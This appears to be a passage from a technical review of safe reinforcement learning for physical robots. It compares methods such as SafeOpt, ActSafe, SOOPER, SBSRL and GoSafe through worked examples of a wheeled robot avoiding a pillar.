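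All exploration and training took place in simulation. The walking policy trained for about 520 million steps, which would take 120 days of nonstop operation on a real G1. The team then ran the trained policies on a physical G1 and on a small Crazyflie drone, which avoided oncoming obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These tests show that the policies transfer to hardware, as earlier tests showed for CBF-RL. They do not show that RSGF-RL can keep a physical robot safe while it trains.

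### Learning from old data

Recorded data can provide a first policy without a simulator. Wendl and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym with 2 million recorded steps, or about 56 hours of driving at ten steps per second. They used MOPO, an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's motion from the recordings and trains a policy in that model. MOPO is pessimistic, meaning it penalises the policy for going where the model is uncertain. The resulting policies stayed within the cost budget and performed reasonably well, so they could serve as fallback policies for further learning.

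The operator's skill can make the recordings less useful. Suppose someone drives the wheeled robot past the pillar 1,000 times and never comes within 60 cm of it. A cost critic trained on this log may predict 0 everywhere. Pessimism still keeps the policy away from the pillar, but only because the area is unfamiliar, and the policy avoids unfamiliar empty floor just as strongly. If the expected reward from a shortcut near the pillar outweighs the pessimism penalty, the policy can take the shortcut because the critic predicts no cost there.

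A careful log also contains few examples of getting out of trouble. If someone pushes the robot to within 20 cm of the pillar, nothing in the log shows what to do next. Jiang and colleagues used professional drivers to supply the failures, but a simulator is a cheaper source. The RialTo system, which He and Xu describe, scans a real scene into a simulator, adds real demonstrations, and then improves the policy there by trial and error. Across eight tasks, this made the policy over 67 percentage points more robust than imitation alone.

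### One demonstration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested using demonstrations to create a baseline policy and limiting how far the robot explores from it. AutoSERL, the July 2026 method by Liu et al., does something similar with a single demonstration, on a physical arm that is still learning. It replaces a human supervisor with three rules:

- **Stay near the path.** The robot compares its position with a short stretch of the demonstration, which moves forward at every step. If it is more than 2 cm from the nearest point, and that point is ahead of it, a motion planner brings it to within 5 mm of the point.
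- **Go back and replay.** If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, it returns to a safe point on the path and replays the recorded movement from there.
- **Stop helping.** Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the other two rules switch off for the rest of training.

Liu et al. tested AutoSERL on six tasks, using two different robot arms. The table compares it with SERL, which had 20 demonstrations but no interventions, and HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human supervisor. After the training time shown, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials of each task with all interventions off.

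| Task | AutoSERL training time | SERL successes after the same time | HIL-SERL time to reach 50 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 20 out of 50 | 6 min |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 0 out of 50 | 8 min |
| Hanging up a hanger | 33 min | 0 out of 50 | 48 min |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 6 out of 50 | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 0 out of 50 | 70 min |
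| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 0 out of 50 | 45 min |

The robot also improved on the demonstrations. In one test with the power plug, the demonstration took 99 steps and the learned policy took 54.

AutoSERL suits awkwardly shaped obstacles because the permitted corridor follows the demonstrator's path. Nobody has to write a margin function, and the robot doesn't have to discover the obstacles by hitting them. But the method comes with no proof of safety, and Liu et al. measured success and training time, not collisions. Tight limits on movement also provided part of the protection, and they are the main protection left once the rules switch off. In the USB task, the gripper could move only 3 cm to either side of its starting position and turn by about half a degree.

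The two rules also depend on each other. Without the replay rule, the robot did worse than SERL because the path rule could steer it into positions where it got stuck. Liu et al. acknowledge that one demonstration isn't enough for tasks that can fail in many ways. A person still had to mark each success.

### Stopping, retracting and hovering

The simplest fallback policy is one an engineer writes by hand. For example, a wheeled robot brakes, an arm retracts along the path it came by, and a drone hovers. Such a controller needs no training data, but writing it requires some knowledge of the robot, such as how strong its brakes are.

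Control theory offers a way to check the controller near a resting position. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) suggests sampling many possible models of the robot and looking for one Lyapunov function that works for all of them. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that the controller has to keep reducing, so a robot that starts with a low value stays close to rest. The check covers only a region around the resting position, and only robots that resemble the sampled models.

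Stopping is sometimes unsafe. A robot arm that has trapped someone's hand against a table has to move to release it. In Mestres and colleagues' arena, obstacles flew towards the drone, so hovering would have led to a collision.

A walking humanoid can't just freeze either. If its centre of mass is 0.8 m above the ground and moving forward at 1 m/s, a simple pendulum model predicts that it has to place a foot about 29 cm ahead to come to rest. That point is usually beyond the toes of its standing foot, so the robot has to take another step before it can stop. An emergency stop therefore requires the robot to know how to walk, and that skill probably has to come from a simulator.

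Some safety proofs leave out the problem of finding a first safe policy. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method, MASE, for assuming an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state. On a real robot, the fallback has to start while the robot can still recover.

### Why learn on the robot at all?

If a simulator can produce a safe policy, an engineer may see no reason to let a physical robot explore. This argument is strong for walking, because a simulated robot can fall millions of times without damage, while 120 days of practice on a real humanoid is unattractive even when done carefully.

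However, the evidence for transfer is weaker than the number of successes suggests. He and Xu examined one transfer claim from each of 185 papers and found no independent replication of any. Policies trained in simulation can also perform worse than those trained on real data. In one set of tasks He and Xu describe, policies trained on realistic simulated images succeeded 86% of the time on the real robot, compared with 98% for policies trained on real data.

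Learning on hardware can close such gaps. When Wendl and colleagues continued training on a real race car, the car earned roughly twice the reward it had with the simulator-trained policy and stayed within its cost budget. But the car was small and the obstacles were tyres, and the same experiment would be much harder to justify with a full-size car.

The choice between training in simulation and training on a real robot seems to depend mainly on whether the task involves contact, which simulators model poorly. A robot can learn to avoid a pillar without an accurate model of the collision. Inserting a plug does require getting the contact right, and AutoSERL learned to do that on a real arm in eight minutes.

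## How can a robot enlarge the region it knows to be safe?

A fallback policy keeps a robot safe but usually performs poorly. To do better, the robot has to try behaviour that nobody has tested on it, with some reason to expect that behaviour to be safe. Several methods use data to provide that reason. They start with a small known-safe region, which is the set of states or policies certified as safe from the data so far. The robot tries something inside this region, and the method uses the result to enlarge the region slightly.

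These methods are pessimistic about safety but optimistic about reward and information. The robot may try a policy only if it would be safe in the worst case consistent with the data. Among the policies that pass this test, it prefers one that might earn a high reward or teach it a lot. If the robot were pessimistic about reward and information too, it would tend to repeat its first safe policy forever, whereas a robot that was optimistic about everything would eventually drive into the pillar.

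### Trying one setting at a time

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, applies this principle to a controller with a few adjustable settings. In each trial, the robot runs with one combination of settings and measures its performance and safety margin. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once. It gives the smallest distance to an obstacle during the trial as one example of a safety margin.

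Suppose the wheeled robot has one setting $a$, its sideways offset in metres as it passes the pillar. The margin is $g(a) = |a| - 0.5$. The engineer doesn't know this formula, but does know that moving the path sideways by 10 cm can't change the margin by more than 10 cm. In other words, the margin has a Lipschitz constant of $L = 1$. After a trial at $a$, SafeOpt certifies every other setting $a'$ for which

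$$g(a) - L\,|a' - a| \ \ge\ 0$$

A trial at 0.8 measures a margin of 0.3, so it certifies everything within 0.3 of 0.8. The robot can then try the outer edge of the certified interval:

| Offset tried | Measured margin | Certified offsets so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.9 |

The interval grows quickly outwards because the margin doubles with each trial. It never extends below 0.5, where the robot would hit the pillar. An offset of −0.8 is just as safe as 0.8, but the robot can't reach it with steps of this kind.

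How much each trial certifies as safe depends on the Lipschitz constant, as it did in safe equilibrium exploration. If the engineer cautiously chooses $L = 2$, the first trial certifies only 0.65 to 0.95, and the robot needs more trials to cover the same ground. If the engineer chooses $L = 0.5$, which is too small, the first trial certifies 0.2 to 1.4, and a robot that tries 0.2 hits the pillar.

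Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a lower confidence bound on the margin instead of the measured value. It gets this bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at untried settings, with error bars that widen farther from the data. If the lower bound at 0.8 is 0.25, the first trial certifies settings from 0.55 to 1.05 as safe.

SafeOpt uses the upper ends of the error bars to decide what to try next. Its candidates are certified settings that might perform best and those that might certify new settings if their margin proved as large as the data allow. It tries the candidate it is most uncertain about. If short detours earn more reward, the robot may try offsets near 0.5, but it may also try wide detours because they could enlarge the region.

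Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no trial violates a constraint. After a finite number of trials, the algorithm also finds a setting that performs almost as well as the best one it can safely reach. The proof assumes a finite list of settings, at least one that is safe from the start, and known limits on how irregular the performance and margin functions can be. They used the method to tune the controller of a physical quadrotor drone, and used data from one flying speed to choose safe settings for another.

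If the robot's only safety sensor is a bumper, SafeOpt can't enlarge the safe region. Suppose a trial scores $v \ge 0$ without contact and $u < 0$ with contact, and the candidate offsets are 10 cm apart. Somewhere the score falls from $v$ to $u$ between two neighbouring candidates, so $L$ must be at least $(v - u)/0.1$. From a safe trial, SafeOpt can then guarantee only that a neighbour scores at least $v - 0.1L$. This bound is at most $u$, which is below zero, so the robot can't certify even the next candidate.

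### A cheaper version for a robot arm

A Gaussian process gets slower as data accumulate. In the simplest implementation, processing ten times as many trials takes a thousand times as long. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken at nearby settings. The computing time for this average grows at most in proportion to the number of trials.

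Averaging over settings up to a distance $\lambda$ away can make the estimated margin wrong by as much as $L\lambda$, even when the measurements are perfect. With $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the wheeled robot would have to allow for an extra error of 10 cm. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this error but leaves fewer measurements to average, so the robot needs more trials.

The algorithm, CoLSafe, has guarantees similar to SafeOpt's. Baumann and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a physical Franka arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. A safe first setting for such a task can be one that barely moves the arm. In a simulation with two settings to tune, CoLSafe certified a much larger region than SafeOpt after the first trial and had stopped expanding it by the 60th. The difference in speed probably depends on the constants given to each algorithm,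 since CoLSafe used a Lipschitz constant of 1.75 and SafeOpt relied on its own assumptions about smoothness.

Neither algorithm suits a policy with many parameters, because the number of parameter combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, as it does for grids of states. Both also reduce each trial to a few numbers, which discards the information each step gives about how the robot moves.

### Learning a model of the motion

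A model of the robot's motion makes use of those steps, and it can predict the cost of a policy that the robot has never run. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, three algorithms from overlapping groups at ETH Zurich, all work this way. After $n$ episodes, the model predicts the next state as $\mu_n(s,a)$, with a model uncertainty of $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The robot's true motion $f$ should satisfy

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \ \le\ \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

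for every state and action, where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the error bars. Any function within these limits is a *plausible model*. As the robot collects data the limits tighten, and fewer models remain plausible.

A policy is known to be safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget $d$ in every plausible model. Data that rule out dangerous models, such as those with very weak brakes, therefore increase the number of policies the robot can safely try, as in safe equilibrium exploration.

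All three safety proofs assume that random disturbances have a bell-shaped distribution and are independent from step to step. They also assume that the true motion is smooth, with a known limit on its complexity, which ensures that the error bars contain it with high probability. Finally, they assume that the robot starts with at least one safe policy. The algorithms differ in how they check the budget and how they get the robot to explore.

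### ActSafe: explore first, exploit later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, divide training into two stages. In the first, the robot ignores the task. In each episode it runs the known-safe policy whose path should pass through the most model uncertainty:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert \sigma_{n-1}(s_t, a_t) \rVert\Big]$$

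Here $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the set of known-safe policies and $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of plausible models. The inner maximum is optimistic because it selects the plausible model in which the robot would learn the most. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage begins and the robot maximises the task's reward within the enlarged safe set.

The first stage is needed because a robot that pursues only reward may never collect the data needed to certify a better policy. Suppose the wheeled robot can safely creep past the pillar at 0.5 m/s. If every faster policy it has certified earns less reward, perhaps because it takes a wider route, the robot keeps creeping and never learns how its brakes work at 1 m/s. In the first stage, it would test its brakes at that speed on open floor.

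The theoretical version adds a new policy to the safe set only if it is close enough to one already in the set, by a strict measure of closeness. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, disturbances are about 1 cm, and the Lipschitz constant of the motion is 1. If the commands of two policies always differ by 0.001, the measure's bound on the extra cost is at least 1,000, although no episode can cost more than 100. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement. Their practical version drops the closeness rule and directly checks each policy's worst cost over the plausible models.

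They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. After enough exploration, the final policy is also nearly as good as the best policy the robot can reach in a given number of expansions. The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

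In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A variant that used only the average model and ignored its uncertainty was unsafe, although it eventually earned more reward. In Safety Gym, with camera images as input and neural networks as the model, ActSafe greatly reduced violations compared with earlier methods. But it first needed 200,000 steps of data collection, more than five hours of driving at ten steps per second, during which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour.

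### SOOPER: hand over before the budget runs out

A robot that spends its first episodes learning how it moves may perform its task poorly during them. With SOOPER, the method by Wendl and colleagues, the robot works on the task from the first episode. The learning policy controls the robot, and a fallback policy takes over if the episode is about to exceed its cost limit.

Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The robot carries out the learning policy's action $a_t$ only if

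$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) \ <\ d$$

Here $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected future cost if the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then follows the fallback policy. SOOPER makes this estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty proportional to the model uncertainty along the trajectory. If the sum reaches $d$, the fallback policy controls the robot for the rest of the episode.

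Suppose the robot is crossing a muddy patch where each step costs 1, with a budget of 3 and $\gamma = 1$. It has taken one muddy step, and the learning policy proposes another. That step would cost 1, the fallback would probably incur another 0.5 while leaving the mud, and the penalty for uncertainty is 0.2. The total is $1 + 1.7 = 2.7$, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the step. If the policy then proposes a third muddy step with the same estimate, the total is $2 + 1.7 = 3.7$, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over. The expected final cost is then at most $2 + 0.7 = 2.7$, because the previous check already included the cost of leaving the mud.

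The learning policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends when the fallback would take over. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. Suppose the robot loses one point of reward per step. The fallback's wide detour takes 40 steps and scores −40, while a safe shortcut takes 30 and scores −30. A risky shortcut triggers the handover after 15 steps, and the fallback then needs another 35, for a score of −50. The policy therefore learns the safe shortcut without anyone having to choose a penalty for triggering the handover.

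In two simulated tasks, ending the episodes led the robot to need the fallback less often as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, the policy received no signal that it was triggering the fallback and continued to incur high costs.

SOOPER encourages exploration by adding a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward. It therefore needs no separate exploration stage, and its proof can cover the reward lost during learning. The total loss over $N$ episodes, compared with always using the best permitted policy, grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$ as long as the amount left to learn grows slowly. Quadrupling the number of episodes then roughly halves the average loss per episode. The proof for ActSafe limits only the loss of the final policy.

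SOOPER's safety guarantee also covers every episode with probability at least $1 - \delta$, but SOOPER relies on two strong assumptions about the fallback. The fallback must stay within budget in every initially plausible model. Its expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy in every state, including states that only the learning policy would visit. If the second condition fails, the robot converges to the best policy that this fallback can protect. With a fallback that only brakes, for example, the robot might never learn to swerve past the pillar at speed.

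A good fallback also helps with learning. In a simulated task with an unusually small goal, SOOPER used a policy trained on a larger goal as both its fallback and its starting point. An earlier method, SAILR, started from the same policy but braked whenever it detected danger. It stayed within budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Starting from scratch, neither method solved the task within 200 episodes.

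### SBSRL: a policy that works in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that penalties for uncertainty can make a robot too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, replaces both with constraints. It draws $M$ possible models of the motion, $f^1$ to $f^M$, and chooses the policy that solves

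$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \ \text{ for every } m, \qquad J_\sigma(\pi, \mu_n) \ge d_\sigma$$

$J_r$, $J_c$ and $J_\sigma$ are the expected totals of reward, cost and model uncertainty over an episode. The first constraint keeps the policy's expected cost below the budget by a small margin $\Delta$ in each sampled model. The second requires every episode to provide a minimum amount of information.

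Suppose the robot drives at the pillar at 2 m/s, and the five sampled models have braking rates of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s². Under the average model, the robot can start braking 1 m from the pillar. But if the true rate is 1.8, it needs 1.11 m to stop, so it crashes. SBSRL also has to satisfy the model with the lowest braking rate, so the robot starts braking at 1.25 m and stops in time. If the data later show that the rate is at least 1.75, SBSRL moves the 1.6 model up to 1.75, and the robot can wait until 1.14 m to brake.

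The information constraint changes the robot's choice of policy only when the most rewarding policy passes through too few uncertain states. The robot then has to give up some reward to learn more. When no safe policy can provide the minimum information, the robot has little left to learn safely, so exploration ends and the algorithm returns the most rewarding policy that passes the safety checks. In the simulated pendulum task, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

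Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy the robot runs has an expected cost within the budget. The robot must start with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget in every initially plausible model. Under further smoothness conditions, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as any the robot could reach through a continuous series of policies that all stay below the budget by at least a small margin.

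The proof requires at least one sampled model to be very close to the truth. For a robot with four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, disturbances of 2 cm and 0.5 of the budget to spare, the model must match to within about half a thousandth of a millimetre. The proof also sets the number of models to sample. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a complexity limit of 2, one part of the formula for this number alone requires about 9,000 models, and another part raises the number steeply as the required match gets closer.

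The experiments used far fewer models. With 30, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in the pendulum and cart tasks while earning close to the best possible reward, whereas a version that checked only the average model violated it in both. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is a conservative worst case. The main simulations also sampled each step of the motion independently, a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover.

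### Does a bumper satisfy the proofs?

A bumper's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the pillar's surface, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The three proofs treat such a cost differently:

| Algorithm | Stated condition on the cost | Where the condition enters |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Lipschitz and bounded | The Lipschitz constant is part of the closeness measure |
| SOOPER | Lipschitz and bounded | The uncertainty penalty uses only the largest possible cost |
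| SBSRL | Bounded | The reserve $\Delta$ uses only the largest possible cost |

ActSafe's theoretical version and SOOPER's theorem as written both exclude bumper signals, while SBSRL's proof allows them. SOOPER's safety argument, however, doesn't seem to need the Lipschitz condition that excludes them.

A bounded cost can be enough because disturbances smooth out the jump. Suppose the robot aims to stop near the pillar and disturbances shift its stopping point with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The expected bumper reading is 0.5 if it aims for the surface, 0.16 if it aims for 2 cm away and 0.02 if it aims for 4 cm away. Each reading is still 0 or 1, but the proofs are about the average reading, which changes gradually with distance.

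When disturbances are small, this smoothing is weak, and the penalty has to be large to compensate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, disturbances of 2 cm, a largest cost of 1 and $\beta = 2$, SOOPER's formula gives a weight on model uncertainty of about 30,000, so an uncertainty of 1 mm adds 30 to the predicted cost of a single step. With this weight, a robot would switch to its fallback almost immediately. The practical version makes the weight adjustable. In a simulated test, higher values kept the robot within budget, and lower ones earned more reward.

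A more basic difficulty is that all three analyses assume a known cost function. How the robot skids can be unknown at the start, but the algorithm can add up the cost of an imagined drive only if it is given the states that would trigger the bumper. The theorems therefore apply to a robot that has a map of the pillar and is learning to drive, whereas the wheeled robot has no map.

Wendl and colleagues extend their analysis to unknown costs, provided the cost function is itself smooth and of limited complexity. A robot can then infer the cost near a point it has measured. A cost that jumps at an unknown place doesn't meet this condition, which is also why SafeOpt can't enlarge the safe region using a bumper's signal. In their experiments, the researchers use neural networks to learn the cost, and the proofs don't cover the result.

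### The race-car experiments

Researchers have used both SOOPER and SBSRL to train a physical robot, a fast remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands per second. Cameras around the arena track its position. The measurements and the car's responses are both delayed, which makes the car hard to control.

In the SOOPER experiment, the car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The doubling of reward described earlier is an average over five random seeds, all using a fallback from a simple physics simulator. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, which took about ten minutes to collect. The car again improved and stayed within budget.

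The SBSRL experiment used a similar task, with three random seeds and 75 episodes per run. The algorithm began with 25,000 real steps from a safe but mediocre policy. It received recent measurements and commands as well as the current ones to cope with the delays. These inputs totaled 45 numbers, which is too many for a Gaussian process to handle well. Five neural networks served as the sampled models. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within budget.

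A second version began with the same data but checked only the average predicted cost, and it incurred higher costs during training. This comparison is the best hardware evidence that pessimism helps, since the two versions differed in little else, but three runs each is a small sample. Vignola and colleagues say that their theorems don't apply to the version with neural networks.

In the SBSRL experiment, the car could hit the tyres and stay within budget. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the researchers set the budget at 15 to allow minor contacts. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if one collision at 2 m/s would use up the whole budget, the car could instead have four at 1 m/s.

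SOOPER's cost was also zero unless the car entered a tyre's outline or left the arena. Inside an outline, the cost at each step equalled the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added less to the total than a crash. Both experiments reported total cost averaged over the runs, not the number of contacts. The results therefore support the claim that the average cost of training stayed low, but they don't show that the car had no violations, or even that each episode stayed within budget. The SOOPER cost also jumps at a tyre's edge, which violates the Lipschitz condition in the method's theorem.

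### Planning a way back at every step

A robot that must avoid even gentle contact needs to check every step, and it can do this with model predictive control. As with a predictive filter, the robot plans a short sequence of actions at each step and carries out only the first. To explore safely, it looks for a plan that passes through states it is uncertain about but ends somewhere it knows to be safe. The whole path must satisfy $h(s_t) \ge 0$ in every plausible model.

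A robot can enlarge the region it knows to be safe by taking measurements that are safe even in the worst case it considers possible. For example, a robot that knows only that its brakes provide between 1 and 2 m/s² can test them at 1 m/s if its plan leaves at least 0.5 m for stopping, the distance it would need with the weakest braking. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* follows the same principle by requiring a safe way to each new measurement point and back.

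However, Wendl and colleagues point out that many of these methods don't guarantee that the robot ends up with the best policy. They also require a lot of computation. If a car receives 60 commands per second, the solver has about 17 milliseconds to compute each plan, and it can still get stuck on one side of an obstacle. SOOPER and SBSRL do most of this computation between episodes and only run neural networks during the drive.

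The two approaches have begun to overlap. Vignola and colleagues based SBSRL's safety check on a predictive controller that tests each plan in every sampled model. A related controller also requires a minimum amount of information as a constraint. Vignola and colleagues name combining state-wise safety, high-probability guarantees and general learned policies as a goal for future work.

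## Can a robot reach a safe region cut off from its own?

If a wall completely separates a robot from its goal, the safe set is disconnected and the robot has no safe path to the goal. Learning can't change that, so someone has to open a door or carry the robot across.

The exploration method in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) has this limit because, like the one in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, it requires a safe way to each new state and back. This rules out the far side of the wall, which the robot can't reach safely. It also rules out the floor below a ledge that the robot can drop off but not climb, even if nothing down there could harm the robot, because it would have no safe way back.

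In the pillar example, by contrast, the floor is connected but the set of safe policies is not, because every offset between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the pillar. The robot can skip those offsets by passing the pillar at 0.8 in one episode, returning to the start, and passing at −0.8 in the next, all without a violation. The only difficulty is that it has no evidence that −0.8 is safe before trying it.

SafeOpt can't show that a distant setting is safe, because it certifies only settings close to those it has tried. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weakness is general to methods that learn safety with a Gaussian process from a single task. Far from the data, the model's prediction returns to its initial assumption. If that assumption is an average safety margin of zero, the model gives a distant setting a 50%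 chance of being safe, however many trials the robot completes in its own region.

### Interrupting a risky trial

SafeOpt assumes that nobody can intervene once a trial has started. In practice, a robot can often abandon a bad run partway through. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to test policies that might be unsafe. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. From the usual start, explore settings with SafeOpt.
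2. Vary the starting state as well, and learn from which states each policy is safe. These policies become the fallbacks.
3. Try distant settings. If the robot reaches the border of the states that have a fallback, interrupt the trial and switch to the fallback.

If a risky trial finishes without interruption, GoSafe adds the setting to the known-safe region and returns to stage 1 to explore around it. An interrupted setting may still be safe, so GoSafe can retry it when more states have a fallback.

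To apply this to the pillar, suppose the robot can measure its distance from the surface and stop instantly. It drives sideways to $y = a$, then straight past the pillar, then back to $y = 0$. Stage 1 certifies offsets from 0.5 to 2.9, as before.

The engineer also adds standing still to the list of policies. In stage 2, someone sets the robot down in different places, where it stands still and measures its distance from the pillar. At (−2, 0) the distance is 1.5 m, so standing still is safe anywhere in the circle of radius 1.5 m around that point. The next four starts, at (−1, −1), (−0.5, −1.7), (0.5, −1.7) and (1.5, −1), each lie inside a circle certified earlier. Together, the five circles cover the whole route for $a = -0.8$.

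In stage 3, the robot tries $a = -0.8$. It always has a fallback, so nothing interrupts it, and it passes the pillar with a margin of 0.3 m. Stage 1 then certifies offsets from −1.1 to −0.5 and expands outwards from there. If the robot tries −0.3 instead, it heads for the pillar but stops when it leaves the last circle, about 1 cm from the pillar's surface.

Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no trial in any stage causes a violation. The proof assumes a known limit on how sharply the margin changes with the starting state as well as with the settings. A robot with only a bumper therefore can't explore any further with GoSafe than with SafeOpt. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best policy only if that policy's path stays among states for which the robot can safely learn a fallback.

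The team tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The algorithm tuned two settings of the controller that keeps the pole upright. It ran 20 trials in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2 before searching for new regions. Most of the risky trials ended early, but one eventually revealed a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped, even when the team repeated the whole procedure.

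A rival method, EIC, discourages settings that are likely to fail but doesn't forbid them. It found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed more than 11 extra trials for each failure it avoided. EIC's model also assumed smoother behaviour, which let it explore in larger steps, so safety alone may require fewer extra trials.

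### Learning fallbacks from ordinary runs

GoSafe divides the robot's states into cells, which becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the state. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a separate second stage. If a policy has driven the robot safely through a state, switching to that policy in that state is also safe, because what happens next depends only on the current state. Each safe run therefore provides a fallback for every state along its path.

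This argument works for a state-wise constraint but not for a cumulative one, because the parts of a run before and after the switch can each stay within a cost budget but together exceed it.

During a risky trial, the robot in state $s$ continues only if it has a stored state $s'$ and a policy with

$$\ell \ \ge\ L\,\big(|s - s'| + \Xi\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a cautious estimate of that policy's margin, $L$ limits how sharply the margin changes from one state to another, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements.

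With this check, the wheeled robot never gets past the right-hand side of the pillar. The widest detours on the left have a margin of 1.5 m, so with $L = 1$ and $\Xi = 2$ cm the robot can stray up to 1.48 m from its starting point. With $a = -0.8$, it gets as far as $x = -0.75$ before a fallback takes over. Beside the pillar, every left-hand policy would steer the robot into it, so there is no fallback to learn. Standing still doesn't help either, because the robot then stores no states other than the start.

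Sukhija and colleagues expect the best policies to visit much the same states as other safe policies. That is plausible when the policies differ only in a controller's settings, since two quite different combinations of settings can move an arm along nearly the same path. It is less plausible for routes on opposite sides of an obstacle, which pass through different states.

For the pillar, redesigning the policy would be easier. Suppose a second setting determines how far the robot drives before it stops. The robot can shorten its left-hand route until it stops a metre before the pillar's centre, shift the offset from 0.8 to −0.8, and then lengthen the route again. Every policy along the way is safe, so the two sides are connected and SafeOpt can cross in small steps. But each extra setting multiplies the number of combinations to search.

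GoSafeOpt tuned controllers for a seven-joint Franka arm. In a simulated reaching task, a grid search first confirmed that the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, GoSafeOpt found the other region and came close to the best controller on the grid, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting point. About 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, or roughly four failures in 4,000. The failures occurred during ordinary local exploration, not during the risky trials.

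The team then ran GoSafeOpt on the physical arm, which had to follow a path close to a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, GoSafeOpt had no failures and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. The fallback sometimes had to turn the arm away from the wall. This is good evidence that learned fallbacks can protect hardware during risky trials. However, the team couldn't establish that the safe settings were disconnected on the real arm, so the evidence for crossing a gap comes from the simulation and the pendulum.

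### Waiting or accelerating

The car at the junction faces a gap within a single decision. It can wait or accelerate hard, but anything in between causes a crash. NCS-LSVI, the algorithm by Roknilamouki and colleagues, lets the car learn about hard acceleration from gentle acceleration by assuming a linear cost:

$$c(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \gamma^*, \qquad c(s,a) \le \tau$$

The designer supplies the features $\phi$ and the limit $\tau$, and the car has to learn the weights $\gamma^*$.

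Suppose the only feature is the acceleration $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost is how far the car drifts sideways in its lane. The true cost is $0.3a$ and the limit is 0.3. The car measures the cost at $a = 0.1$, with a typical error of 0.02 per measurement. Extrapolating to $a = 0.8$, where the true cost is 0.24, multiplies any error in the average by eight. If we add two standard deviations for safety, the estimate there is typically about 0.34 after 10 trials, which is over the limit, and 0.27 after 100, which is under it. The car can then accelerate at 0.8 without having tried any value between 0.1 and 0.8.

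Under SafeOpt's Lipschitz limit, a robot can use the result of a trial to judge only similar actions. Assuming that the cost is linear lets it use the result to help predict the cost of any action, but this is a much stronger assumption. If a car's tyres start to slip under hard acceleration, the cost rises faster than the linear model predicts and the car leaves its lane.

The same trick would work for the pillar if the engineer used $|a|$ as a feature, since the margin is $|a| - 0.5$. Trials at 0.8 would then reveal as much about −0.8 as about 0.8. But this works only because the engineer has assumed that both sides are alike, and a chair on the right would make that assumption false.

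### Keeping the estimate from jumping

A gap also means that a small error can abruptly change the best permitted action, which dropped from 2/3 to 1/3 in the earlier example. With the car's limit of 0.3, this drop happens if its cautious estimate of the weight rises from 0.449 to 0.451.

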